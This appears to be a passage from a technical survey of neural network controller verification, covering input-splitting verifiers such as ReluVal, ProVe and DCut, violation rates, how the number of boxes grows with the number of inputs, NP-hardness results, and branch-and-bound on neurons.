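A verifier that always halves the longest side reaches that size after finitely many splits and then stops. For the braking controller between 10.15 and 20 m, the command is −4 m/s², the margin is 1 m/s², and plain intervals overestimate by 200 m/s² per metre of box length. The boxes can therefore be at most 5 mm long, so that stretch needs about 2,000 of them. Symbolic intervals give tighter bounds, so they need only a handful of boxes for the same stretch.

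The procedure also stops if some state violates the limit. Because the network is continuous, the command also exceeds $c$ at all nearby states. Once the box containing the violating state is small enough, the command therefore exceeds $c$ at the box's centre too.

If the maximum equals the limit exactly, the margin is zero and the verifier may keep splitting forever. A minimum box size prevents this. If a box reaches that size undecided, the verifier returns "unknown", so it remains sound but is no longer complete.

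### Choosing the axis

The choice of axis can't make a proof wrong, but it affects how many boxes the proof needs. Splitting the steering network's range of distances instead of its range of angles would have given upper bounds of 20 and 21 and required another split.

ReluVal chooses the axis by estimating how much each input can change the output across the current box. It works backwards through the network to compute an interval for the derivative of the output with respect to each input. A ReLU has derivative 1 if its input is positive throughout the box and 0 if its input is negative throughout. For an ambiguous neuron, ReluVal uses the interval from 0 to 1. Multiplying by the weights, layer by layer, gives an interval $[\underline{g}_j, \overline{g}_j]$ for input $j$. If $w_j$ is the width of the box along that input, the score is

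$$S_j = \max\left(|\underline{g}_j|,\, |\overline{g}_j|\right) w_j,$$

and ReluVal halves the input with the highest score. The steering network's output simplifies to $x + 2y$, so the derivatives are 1 for the distance and 2 for the angle. The widths are 2 and 4, so the scores are 2 and 8, and ReluVal correctly picks the angle. For the braking controller, the score of the speed is always zero, so ReluVal would halve only the distance, as above. (The pseudocode that Wang and colleagues print uses $\overline{g}_j w_j$ alone, which would overlook an input that strongly lowers the output.)

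If the interval bounding the output's derivative with respect to an input excludes zero, the output only rises or only falls along that input, so its extreme values occur at the two ends of the input's range. ReluVal then checks only those ends and never splits that range.

Compared with splitting the inputs in a fixed order, the gradient-based choice reduced the average depth of splitting by 10.85% and the running time by up to 96.04%. A small reduction in depth can save this much time because the number of boxes can double with every level. If it did double at every level of a tree 40 levels deep, a 10.85% reduction would remove 4.3 levels and cut the number of boxes about twentyfold. Simpler rules may not help much. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) reports that splitting the biggest area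 first was not significantly better than splitting at random.

### ACAS Xu as a benchmark

Much of the evidence on splitting comes from the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Splitting works with so few inputs, but the 300 neurons still make the networks hard to verify.

Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on 15 properties, and it settled all of them. One took about four hours, and Reluplex had still not settled it after more than five days. They report an average speed-up of 200-fold over Reluplex, but the range was from almost nothing (117,243 seconds against Reluplex's 123,420) to more than 24,000-fold. Some of the gain probably comes from hardware, since ReluVal can check many boxes at once on different processor cores, which is hard to do with solvers like Reluplex.

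In another experiment, ReluVal kept splitting after finding a violation, to map where the violations were. Wang and colleagues fixed four inputs and let the distance vary from 400 to 10,000. ReluVal divided this range into about 262,000 intervals, proved 163,915 of them safe and found violations in 98,229. The network was safe up to a distance of 6,402 and unsafe beyond it. One interval remained undecided, as one would expect, because an interval that contains the boundary between safe and unsafe distances can't be wholly safe or unsafe, however short it is.

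### ProVe and the violation rate

In that experiment, about 37.5% of the range was unsafe. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, calls this share the violation rate and makes it the main output of their tool, ProVe. Their 2020 paper had already defined the rate but estimated the output range from sampled points, which is fast but not sound. ProVe uses interval propagation instead.

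They want a rate because policies trained by reinforcement learning rarely satisfy a broad rule, such as "never turn towards a close obstacle", in every state. A yes-or-no check would return "falsified" for nearly all of them, so it wouldn't help anyone choose between two policies.

ProVe stores the undecided boxes in a matrix, with one row per box and two columns per input for the lower and upper limits. Multiplying this matrix by a second one halves every box along the same axis. A graphics processor then propagates plain intervals through the network for many rows at once, and ProVe removes the boxes it has decided and splits the rest again. Plain intervals give loose bounds, so ProVe needs more boxes than a tighter method would, but each box takes little compute. The ProVe paper argues that symbolic bounds are hard to compute in parallel. This objection is now much weaker, because α-CROWN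 computes its bounds on graphics processors.

ProVe took 1,163 seconds on the 15 ACAS Xu properties, and Neurify took 25,527, of which 19,352 were on a single property. On the other 14, ProVe was about 7.5 times faster in total, though slower on four of them.

ProVe limits the number of splits with a precision parameter $\varepsilon$. For a wheeled robot, the paper sets $\varepsilon$ to the precision of the distance sensor. However, the splitting matrix as printed also uses $\varepsilon$ to move the two halves apart. An interval from $a$ to $b$ becomes one that ends at $(a+b)/2 - \varepsilon b$ and another that starts at $(a+b)/2 + \varepsilon b$. No box covers the gap between them, so the soundness argument above doesn't apply to states there. Letting the halves share their boundary fixes this.

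Computing the rate from the boxes is simple. Each halving halves the volume, so a box that results from $s$ halvings makes up $2^{-s}$ of the region. Let $V$ be the total share of the boxes in which every state violates the property, and $U$ the share of the boxes still undecided. Then

$$V \;\le\; \text{violation rate} \;\le\; V + U.$$

For the braking controller, 12 halvings of the distance give $V = 0.37\%$ and $V + U = 0.42\%$, with only two undecided boxes. The true rate is 0.4%. (To get these figures, the verifier has to keep splitting boxes that contain a violation until all their states violate the rule or the boxes reach the minimum size.)

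The violation rate can be lower than the actual probability of failure, because it weights all states equally and a device doesn't visit them equally often. If a controller kept steering its system into a small violating region, its probability of failure would be much higher than the rate. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli call the rate an upper bound on this probability, which isn't true in general. Their example is CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, where the violations lie in rarely visited states.

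The violation rate may still be useful for comparing controllers. The 2021 paper selects six collision-avoidance networks that earned the same reward in training but had violation rates from about 50% down to about 5%. The rules forbade turning left when an intruder was close on the left and turning right when one was close on the right. From the network with the highest violation rate to the one with the lowest, the estimated share of collisions fell at every step, from 14.21% to 0.72%. Six hand-picked networks are weak evidence that the rate is useful for comparison, but they do show that networks with equal rewards can differ greatly in safety.

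While the device is running, a simple program can also check whether the current state lies in one of the violating boxes and override the network if it does. For a robot arm with a low violation rate, searching the list of boxes took less than 0.01 seconds, about the time the arm needs for one movement. At a violation rate of around 12%, the search took 1.02 seconds, which was too slow. Storing the boxes as a tree should speed up the search, because finding the right box then takes only one comparison per halving.

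### From discrete to continuous actions

All three test domains in the 2021 paper have discrete actions: ACAS Xu, a wheeled robot that turns at −90, 0 or 90 degrees per second, and a robot arm whose joints each rotate by a fixed step in either direction. For these networks, ProVe compares bounds on the actions' scores. If one action's upper bound is below another's lower bound, the network never chooses the first action in that box.

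For a continuous command, one compares the bounds on the command itself with its limits. Suppose the allowed range is from $p$ to $q$. The test for each box becomes:

- safe if $\underline{f} \ge p$ and $\overline{f} \le q$;
- violated everywhere if $\overline{f} < p$ or $\underline{f} > q$;
- undecided otherwise, in which case ProVe splits the box.

The rest of the algorithm stays the same. The paper states this form of property, in which an output must lie in a given interval, before it discusses comparisons between actions. If the network outputs several commands, a box is safe only if every command stays within its range, and the whole box is a violation if any one command is out of range throughout the box. If a limit depends on the state, the algorithm again bounds the limit minus the command.

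Corsi, Amir and colleagues later used ProVe on a robot with continuous actions. The network receives 15 distance readings and two numbers for the position of the target, and it outputs a linear and an angular velocity. (They also used a faster variant that estimates the rate with probabilistic guarantees.)

### A limit that halving never reaches

Splitting also improves the bound for the network that computes $\max(x, y)$, which the sloping lines left at 1.5 on the unit square. The difficult spot is the corner where $x$ and $y$ are both 1. Take a box that touches this corner, with $1 - \delta \le x \le 1$ and $1 - \eta \le y \le 1$. In this box, $y - x$ ranges from $-\eta$ to $\delta$, so the second neuron is ambiguous, and its upper line gives

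$$\text{output} \;\le\; x + \frac{\delta}{\delta + \eta}\,(y - x + \eta).$$

The right side is largest at the corner, where it equals

$$1 + \frac{\delta\eta}{\delta + \eta}.$$

This is 1.5 for the whole square and approaches 1 as the box shrinks, but it is greater than 1 whenever both sides are positive. However many times the verifier splits along the axes, some box with positive sides still touches the corner. The true maximum is exactly 1, so the limit of 1 is correct but leaves no margin, and the verifier can never prove it.

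Splitting can prove a limit of 1.001. Hjort and Rezine repeatedly halve $x$ and track the bound on the strip next to the corner. After nine halvings, $\delta = 1/512$ and $\eta = 1$, and the bound is 1.00195. After ten it is 1.00098, which is below the limit. This proves the limit only for that strip. The left half of the square, for instance, has a bound of $7/6$ and needs a split along $y$. When $x$ and $y$ are halved in turn, 27 boxes are enough to prove the limit for the whole square.

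(Monotonicity would be a way out in this example. The output never falls as $x$ or $y$ rises, so its maximum must be at the corner, where it is 1. But ReluVal's shortcut requires a derivative that is always positive or always negative, and here the interval for each derivative runs from 0 to 1.)

### Cutting along the neuron's own boundary

The second neuron is ambiguous because $y - x$ changes sign inside the square. A single cut along the diagonal $x = y$ solves the problem. Where $y \ge x$, the neuron outputs $y - x$, so the network's output is $x + (y - x) = y$, which is at most 1. Where $y \le x$, the neuron outputs zero, so the network's output is $x$, which is also at most 1.

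The pieces are now triangles, but the bounding methods take boxes as input. Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, therefore rotates the axes. The new coordinates are $x' = (y - x)/\sqrt{2}$ and $y' = (x + y)/\sqrt{2}$, and the cut is $x' = 0$. A small linear program finds the range of each new coordinate on one side of the cut. Together these ranges form a rotated box around the triangle.

On the side where $y \ge x$, this box is larger than the triangle, and the output bound is again 1.5. But the analysis shows that the neuron is positive. DCut records this, returns to the original axes and recomputes the bound with the neuron fixed. The output is now $y$, and the bound is 1.

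In deeper layers a neuron's input $z$ is no longer a linear function of the network's inputs $x$, so DCut has only linear bounds $s(x) \le z \le t(x)$. These give up to three pieces, where the neuron is certainly positive ($s(x) \ge 0$), certainly zero ($t(x) \le 0$), or still ambiguous ($s(x) < 0 < t(x)$). The procedure is sound, but Hjort and Rezine don't guarantee that it terminates.

On the ACAS Xu networks, DCut analysed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.53% of the instances, where each instance is a pair of a network and a property. In one instance DCut verified 17,532 subproblems and ReluVal 621,592, and in another the numbers were 64 and 33,000. Yet DCut was faster in only 11.58% of the instances, because it solves linear programs for every cut and ReluVal solves none. It still finished in under 10 seconds in 90.62% of the instances.

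The slanted cuts may not be the only reason for the lower counts, because DCut also uses Neurify's sloping lines, while ReluVal as published uses the looser constants. Neurify makes no slanted cuts in the input space, yet it was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal on ACAS Xu, according to Wang and colleagues. Comparing DCut with a version of ReluVal that uses the same lines would show how much the cuts contribute.

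Hjort and Rezine suspect that their method helps most when a property depends on a strong correlation between some of the inputs. This may well be true of properties of controllers. For example, whether a car has to brake depends on its distance and speed together, so the boundary between braking and not braking is unlikely to run parallel to either axis.

### Learned splitting

Recent work tries to replace hand-written splitting rules with learned ones, but mostly for splitting neurons, where the verifier treats positive and negative inputs to a ReLU as separate cases. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) use reinforcement learning to train an agent to choose which neuron to split next and which of its two cases to explore first. The agent first imitates existing rules, then learns from its own attempts. It is penalised for each choice according to how much of the search tree the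 verifier had to explore below it.

With the agent, the verifier Marabou solved 147 of 170 queries on ACAS Xu safety properties within an hour each, compared with 145 under the best fixed rule. The average time was about 10% lower than with the fastest fixed rule. These are small gains for two hours of training. The choice of fixed rule mattered far more. With pseudo-impact, which *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes as the state of the art in Marabou, the verifier solved only 107 queries.

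*Lookahead Branching* and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) also split neurons. The latter keeps an existing rule for choosing which neuron to split and improves the order in which the verifier visits the subproblems. For closed loops, *Closing the Loop* splits both neurons and the ranges of the state variables.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) presents a verifier that splits inputs and records conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that it has proved impossible in a box. When the verifier splits a box, each half lies inside the original, so the same combinations are impossible there too and the verifier can skip them. The paper tests this on Lyapunov certificates, functions used to prove that a controlled system is stable. The method does not learn where to split, and still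 uses a hand-written rule to choose the axis.

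## How the number of boxes grows with the number of inputs

The braking controller has two inputs, and finding its fault took at most 15 boxes. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and ReluVal took up to four hours to check a property. With 12 inputs, the same method can become infeasible even if the network is no larger.

### Counting the boxes

Rescale each of the $n$ inputs to run from 0 to 1, and cut the region into equal boxes with sides of width $w$. Let $\gamma$ again be the margin. If the upper bound on a box exceeds the true maximum by at most $Kw$, a width of $\gamma/K$ is small enough, as before. That makes $K/\gamma$ boxes along each axis, and in total

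$$\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right)^{n}.$$

For some networks and bounding methods, the error is at most $Kw^2$, where $w$ is the box width. A width of $\sqrt{\gamma/K}$ is then small enough, and the total number of boxes is $(K/\gamma)^{n/2}$. For $K/\gamma = 10$, the totals are as follows.

| Inputs | Boxes if the error is at most $Kw$ | Boxes if the error is at most $Kw^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 |
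| 5 | 100,000 | about 316 |
| 12 | $10^{12}$ | $10^6$ |

A verifier has to cut each side into a whole number of pieces. With four pieces instead of 3.16, the last column becomes 16, 1,024 and about 17 million. At a million boxes per second, 12 inputs would take more than 11 days with the linear error and seconds with the quadratic one.

The margin matters more as the number of inputs grows. If a command's true maximum is −3.6, tightening the limit from −3.0 to −3.3 halves the margin, which multiplies the number of boxes by $2^n$ if the error is linear. That is a factor of 4 for two inputs, 32 for five and 4,096 for 12. A slightly stricter version of an easily proved rule may therefore be impractical to prove, even though the network satisfies it.

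With $n$ inputs, halving $K$ divides the number of boxes by $2^n$, as does doubling the margin, so tighter bounds save more computation when there are more inputs. For a controller with five layers of 20 neurons, CROWN takes about 100 times as much computation per box as interval propagation. If CROWN only halved $K$, it would still take less computation in total with seven or more inputs, because with seven it would need $2^7 = 128$ times fewer boxes.

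### Linear and quadratic errors

The error of interval propagation generally grows linearly with the width of the input interval, even where the network is linear. For example, its upper bound for $2x - x$ is too high by the full width of the interval.

If the activation function is smooth, the error of a linear relaxation grows with the square of the input range's width. A line joining two points of a curve that are $w$ apart deviates from the curve by at most $Mw^2/8$, where $M$ is the largest absolute value of the second derivative between them. For tanh, $M$ is about 0.77, so the gap is at most about $0.1w^2$. Later layers multiply these gaps by their weights and add them up, which changes $K$ but not the exponent. The bound on the squared speed in the cruise-control limit also became a hundred times looser when the range was ten times as wide.

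A ReLU bends only at a single point. If no neuron is ambiguous in a box, the network is linear in that box and the sloping lines are exact, however large the box is. Otherwise, the error is proportional to the box's width. For example, when an ambiguous neuron's input runs from $-w/2$ to $w/2$, the upper line is up to $w/4$ too high. In the network that computes $\max(x, y)$, the bound for a square box of side $w$ at the difficult corner is $w/2$ too high.

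Whether a ReLU network is easier to split than a tanh network depends on how many boxes contain a bend. A neuron in the first layer bends where its input changes sign, which is a flat surface with $n - 1$ dimensions. In a grid with ten boxes per side, a surface perpendicular to one axis passes through one box in ten, and a slanted surface passes through more. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so if the boxes are large, almost all of them probably contain a bend.

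### Why adaptive splitting often does better

The table assumes that all boxes have the same size, but a real verifier splits only the undecided ones. How small the boxes have to be at a state $x$ then depends on the local margin $m(x)$, the difference between the limit and the command there. A box around $x$ passes once its width is about $m(x)/K$, and such a box has a volume of $(m(x)/K)^n$. The total number of boxes is therefore roughly

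$$\int \left(\frac{K}{m(x)}\right)^{n} dx.$$

If the margin is $\gamma$ everywhere, this count is the same as before, but the margin is usually much larger in most places. With five inputs, a part of the region where the margin is ten times as large needs 1/100,000 as many boxes for the same volume. If the margin is small only around a single state and grows steadily with distance from it, halving $\gamma$ adds another layer of boxes around that state instead of multiplying the total by $2^n$.

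Inputs with little influence on the controller's output add few boxes. The braking controller's command does not depend on the speed, so verifying it takes only as many boxes as it would with one input.

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, apply adaptive splitting to aircraft collision-avoidance networks. They start with one box for the whole state space and split any box in which the network could choose more than one action, down to a minimum size. This covered the state space faster than a uniform grid and followed the boundaries between actions more closely. One of their two strategies evaluates the network at the corners of a box before running the verifier. If two corners lead to different actions, the box needs splitting, so the program can skip the verifier. For a continuous command, a corner where the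 command exceeds the limit would already be a violation. But a box with $n$ inputs has $2^n$ corners, which is 32 with five inputs and 4,096 with 12. Their other strategy halves every axis at once, so each split creates $2^n$ new boxes.

Adaptive splitting helps little when the margin is small along a whole surface. Suppose the margin falls to $\gamma$ along a surface with $n - 1$ dimensions. The boxes that touch the surface must be about $\gamma/K$ wide, and there are about $(K/\gamma)^{n-1}$ of them. For 12 inputs and $K/\gamma = 10$, that is $10^{11}$ boxes, compared with $10^{12}$ for uniform splitting.

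This may be common for controllers with state-dependent limits. A cruise controller that follows other cars as closely as its limit allows will have a small margin at many combinations of distance and speed. Training it to stay further from the limit would make it easier to verify but somewhat reduce its performance.

Computing the violation rate has the same problem, because the margin is zero everywhere on the boundary between safe and unsafe states. To leave only 1% of the volume undecided, the boxes on the boundary must be about 0.01 wide, and covering a slanted boundary takes about $100^{n-1}$ of them for $n$ inputs. That is a single box for one input, as in the ReluVal experiment that varied only the distance to the intruder, and about 100 million boxes for five inputs.

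### NP-hardness

These counts apply to one method, and a better one might avoid the exponential growth. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini relate the worst-case exponential number of verifier calls to the hardness of the problem itself. There are several distinct results on that hardness.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues consider the following problem: given a ReLU network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, is there an input that satisfies all of them? They prove it NP-complete by a reduction from 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The reduction gives the network one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. A negated variable becomes $1 - x$, and a clause with entries $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ becomes

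$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 1 if any entry is 1 and 0 if all are 0. The network's output is the sum over all clauses. It equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause is true, so a fast verifier would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

The inputs are real numbers, however. If they are all 0.5, the entries of every clause add up to 1.5, and the network counts every clause as true, whatever the formula. The paper tries to keep each input close to 0 or 1 by requiring

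$$0 \;\le\; \max(0, \varepsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \varepsilon) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. But at $x = 0.5$ the sum is 0, so the condition allows what it should exclude. Requiring the sum to equal $\varepsilon$ would work, since only $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ satisfy that. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, point out flaws in both halves of the original proof and repair them, so the theorem stands. They also show that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

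Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide for every ReLU network and property whether the property holds. This doesn't imply that any particular controller is hard to verify. The reduction also requires that the number of neurons and inputs be unbounded. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, because one can solve a linear program for each combination of signs. With 100 ReLUs, that could still mean solving $2^{100}$ linear programs.

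Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the opposite question, whether the network is safe, is coNP-hard. A violation has a short proof, which is the state where it occurs. Most complexity theorists expect that some safe networks have no short proof of safety, so a verifier that writes out its proofs may sometimes produce very long ones.

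### Hardness with few inputs

Many controllers have only a few inputs, which limits how quickly the number of sign combinations that can occur grows as neurons are added. A first layer of 20 neurons has $2^{20}$, or about a million, conceivable combinations of signs. With two inputs, though, the neurons' boundaries are 20 lines in a plane, which divide it into at most 211 pieces. The maximum is 21,700 with five inputs and about 911,000 with 12.

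*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extends this to deeper networks. Its algorithm lists the pieces created by the first layer, cuts each of them along the boundaries of the second layer's neurons, and continues to the last hidden layer. It then solves linear programs on each piece. With $n$ inputs and $h$ hidden layers of $k$ neurons, there are on the order of $k^{hn}$ pieces. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, this is polynomial in the size of the network. Two inputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons give about $20^4 = 160{,}000$ pieces, which is manageable. The ACAS Xu networks, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, give about $50^{30}$, or roughly $10^{51}$.

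The number of inputs, $n$, is in the exponent here. Froese and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, it cannot be confined to a separate factor, as in a running time of $2^n N^3$, where $N$ is the size of the network's description. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer. Under the exponential time hypothesis, which roughly states that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables, the exponent of $N$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$. A separate factor would be much better because, for 12 inputs, $2^n$ is 4,096, whereas $N^{12}$ is $10^{36}$ for $N = 1{,}000$.

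Their proof uses networks made of narrow spikes, built from three ReLUs each, like the one hidden in the braking controller. It starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph with nodes in $k$ colours contains $k$ nodes, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other. The network has one input per colour. Each node has a number, and the output has a spike of height 1 wherever an input equals the number of a node of its colour. Each edge adds another spike of height 1 where the inputs for its two nodes' colours add up to the sum of the nodes' numbers. The numbers are 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and so on, chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum and each sum identifies one edge. With three colours, the output reaches 6 if three such nodes exist and is at most 5 otherwise, so checking whether it stays below 5.5 solves the graph problem.

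The margin in this example is at least 0.5, so the difficulty doesn't come from a vanishing margin. Splitting into boxes also solves it, in a number of steps whose exponent is proportional to the number of inputs. In the worst case, then, the exponential growth in the table is not due only to the use of boxes. The theorem still allows a smaller constant in the exponent, such as the $n/2$ that comes with a quadratic error.

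Froese and colleagues also show that approximating the maximum within any constant factor is hard in the same way, so computing a rough range instead of an exact one doesn't avoid the problem. If the number of layers is unlimited, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even for a single input. Each layer can fold the range of its input in two, so the number of pieces can double with every layer.

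All of these proofs rely on specially constructed networks, and a trained controller may be much easier to verify. However, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that slightly perturbing the weights of such constructions does not remove the difficulty. Its author reports using language models substantially to explore the proofs and draft the text, so the result would benefit from independent checking.

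### Computing the violation rate

Counting all violations is at least as hard as finding one. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) prove that counting them is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. They treat the inputs as discrete, with steps as fine as the computer's precision. In their small example, the inputs form a 101 by 101 grid, and 8,951 of the 10,201 points (87.7%) violate the property.

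The proof matches each satisfying assignment of a formula with exactly one violating input. If the inputs are continuous, these isolated points have no volume, so the theorem as stated covers only counts on a grid. Replacing each point with a small cube of fixed size should extend the argument to volumes.

The theorem makes a fast algorithm for the exact rate very unlikely. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) state in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that listing all the safe regions is just as hard, because adding up their sizes would give the count. They also note that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count within a constant factor unless P = NP. For example, an approximation within a factor of two would have to return zero exactly when the count is zero, which would solve the original yes/no problem.

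Estimating the rate is much easier if an absolute error is acceptable. Random sampling can estimate it to within one percentage point with high confidence, and the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

### Controllers that use camera images

The runway controller studied by Katz, Corso and colleagues receives an 8-by-16-pixel image, so it has 128 inputs. Halving the range of each pixel once would create $2^{128}$ boxes, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

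It is also unclear which box to verify when the inputs are pixels. An engineer can state a range in metres for a position on the runway, but a box made from a range for every pixel contains mostly images that look nothing like a runway. A rule that fails on those images may still hold on every image the camera could take. Some earlier methods avoid this problem by calculating the image from the state with an exact geometric formula, but such a formula is rarely available for a real scene.

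Katz, Corso and colleagues replace the formula with a second neural network, called a generator. It takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two latent variables, and outputs an image. The latent variables represent whatever else affects the image, such as where the aircraft is relative to the dashes of the centre line. Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input gives a single network with four inputs, to which the usual methods apply.

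The training data were 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all taken along the same 200 m of runway. A large generator first learned to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, couldn't tell from the simulator's. Since most verifiers need a plain ReLU network, the researchers then trained a smaller one to imitate it, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. (Training the small network directly against the discriminator worked less well. It seemed to produce only views from between the dashes.)

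The proof divides position and heading into 128 intervals each, which gives 16,384 boxes. For each box, the smallest and largest steering angles over all states in the box and all values of the latent variables were computed to within $10^{-4}$, using zonotope bounds and further splitting. Dividing each latent variable into 128 intervals as well would have given 268 million boxes.

They used these ranges and a model of the aircraft's motion to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. The result was inconclusive when the aircraft starts near the edge pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. They also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds and remains there.

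These proofs hold for the images that the generator can produce. The generator has four inputs, so its images form a set with at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional space, and a real image will almost never lie exactly in that set. The proofs don't cover an image outside the set, even if it differs from a generated image by a single pixel. Skid marks, rain or evening light could move an image much further from the set. The researchers also limited the latent variables to between −0.8 and 0.8, instead of −1 and 1, because the generator often produced faulty images at the edges of the range. The narrower range made the proof easier but covers fewer images.

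To measure what the generator misses, the researchers computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. Changing one pixel from white to black is a distance of 1. They define recall as the share of training images within a chosen distance of a generated image. For the generator used in the proof, even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. This suggests that the generator covers the simulator's images well, but the test used the training images, so it may overstate how well the generator would match new ones. A small distance also doesn't guarantee a similar steering command. If the command can change by up to $L$ per unit of distance, the commands for two images a distance $r$ apart could differ by up to $Lr$, and the proof would need at least that much margin.

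Katz, Corso and colleagues suggest adding noise to the generated images in future work. That would bring back 128 inputs, one for the noise in each pixel. But each would vary only over a small interval, so the verifier might need to split only the other four inputs.

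## Branching on neurons and estimating by sampling

The command is hard to bound over a box because some neurons are ambiguous there, meaning their inputs could be positive or negative. Halving the box helps because some of those inputs then keep the same sign throughout a half. A verifier can also split on a neuron directly, bounding the command separately for the cases where the neuron is "on" (positive input) and "off" (negative input). The ReLU is linear in each case, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate that neuron.

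If $k$ neurons are ambiguous in the region, there are at most $2^k$ cases. In each case the network is linear, so a linear program finds the largest command. The bound of $2^k$ doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so a controller with 128 pixel inputs and 10 ambiguous neurons needs at most 1,024 linear programs. Each additional ambiguous neuron doubles this bound.

For the network that computes $\max(x, y)$, branching on the one ambiguous neuron gives the same two cases as cutting the square along its diagonal, so it also proves the limit of 1. If we ignore rounding errors, branching on neurons always terminates, because no approximation is needed once every neuron is fixed as on or off.

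### Which neuron to branch on

Verifiers usually need far fewer than $2^k$ cases. They compute new bounds after every branch and drop a case as soon as its bounds prove the limit. Fixing one neuron can also determine another. Swisa and Katz give a small example, a network that computes

$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$$

for $x$ between −1 and 1 and $y$ between 0 and 1. If the first neuron is off, $x$ is at most 0. Since $y$ is never negative, $x - y$ is then at most 0 too, so the second neuron is also off and the output is 0.

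The order of branching affects how many cases the verifier has to check. Suppose the output limit is 0.1. The largest output of this network is 0, so it satisfies the limit, but without branching, the best linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 2/3. Branching on the first neuron proves that the limit holds in the "off" case, but the bound in the "on" case is still 1/2, so the verifier has to branch on the second neuron as well, which makes three cases. If it branches on the second neuron first, two cases are enough.

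Verifiers use rules of thumb to choose which neuron to split. One rule, polarity, gives priority to neurons whose input range is balanced around zero. Another, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would tighten the bounds. Pseudo-impact records how much earlier splits on each neuron helped.

### How solvers carry out the branching

Reluplex and its successor Marabou are SMT solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a mix of logical and arithmetic conditions. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its input $z$ and its output $r$, and at first ignores the rule that $r = \max(0, z)$. It then uses the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, to find values that satisfy all the linear conditions. If a neuron's values break the ReLU rule, Reluplex changes one of them and continues. It branches on a neuron only after repairing the same pair of values many times.

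Mixed-integer programming represents the two cases by a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1. For a neuron whose input lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the conditions are

$$r \ge 0, \qquad r \ge z, \qquad r \le u\,\delta, \qquad r \le z - l\,(1 - \delta).$$

With $\delta = 1$, they force $r = z$, and with $\delta = 0$, they force $r = 0$. The solver can therefore maximise a continuous command directly, instead of asking a series of yes/no questions. It starts by letting $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating $\delta$ from the two upper limits then gives

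$$r \le \frac{u}{u - l}(z - l),$$

which is the upper line of the usual linear relaxation. The solver then branches by setting $\delta$ to 0 or 1, so it is doing branch and bound on neurons.

α,β-CROWN uses this encoding for smaller networks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. For larger ones it combines branching with backward substitution. The difficulty is that a case such as $z \le 0$ covers only part of the box, while backward substitution bounds a function over the whole box. The solution is to add a penalty with a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. Whenever $z \le 0$,

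$$f(x) \;\le\; f(x) - \beta z,$$

so an upper bound on the right-hand side over the whole box is valid for this case.

In the example from Swisa and Katz, suppose the first neuron is off, so $2x \le 0$. Then $x - y$ is at most $x - y - \beta \cdot 2x$ for any $\beta \ge 0$. Setting $\beta = 1/2$ leaves $-y$, which is never positive, so the second neuron is off too. The verifier finds good multipliers by gradient steps, as it does for the slopes $\alpha$. These operations run well on a graphics processor, which can bound many cases at once. Li and colleagues argue that one reason SMT solvers and mixed-integer programs scale poorly is that they make little use of such hardware.

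NeuralSAT, another recent verifier, also records impossible combinations of neuron states and avoids them in the rest of the search.

### When splitting the inputs is still better

For control problems, Li and colleagues still split the inputs. They first run a gradient search for violations from many starting states, then bound the whole box once before splitting it. They choose the axis to split much as ReluVal does, but use the coefficients of the linear bound in place of the derivatives. Because they already have the bound, this adds almost no computation.

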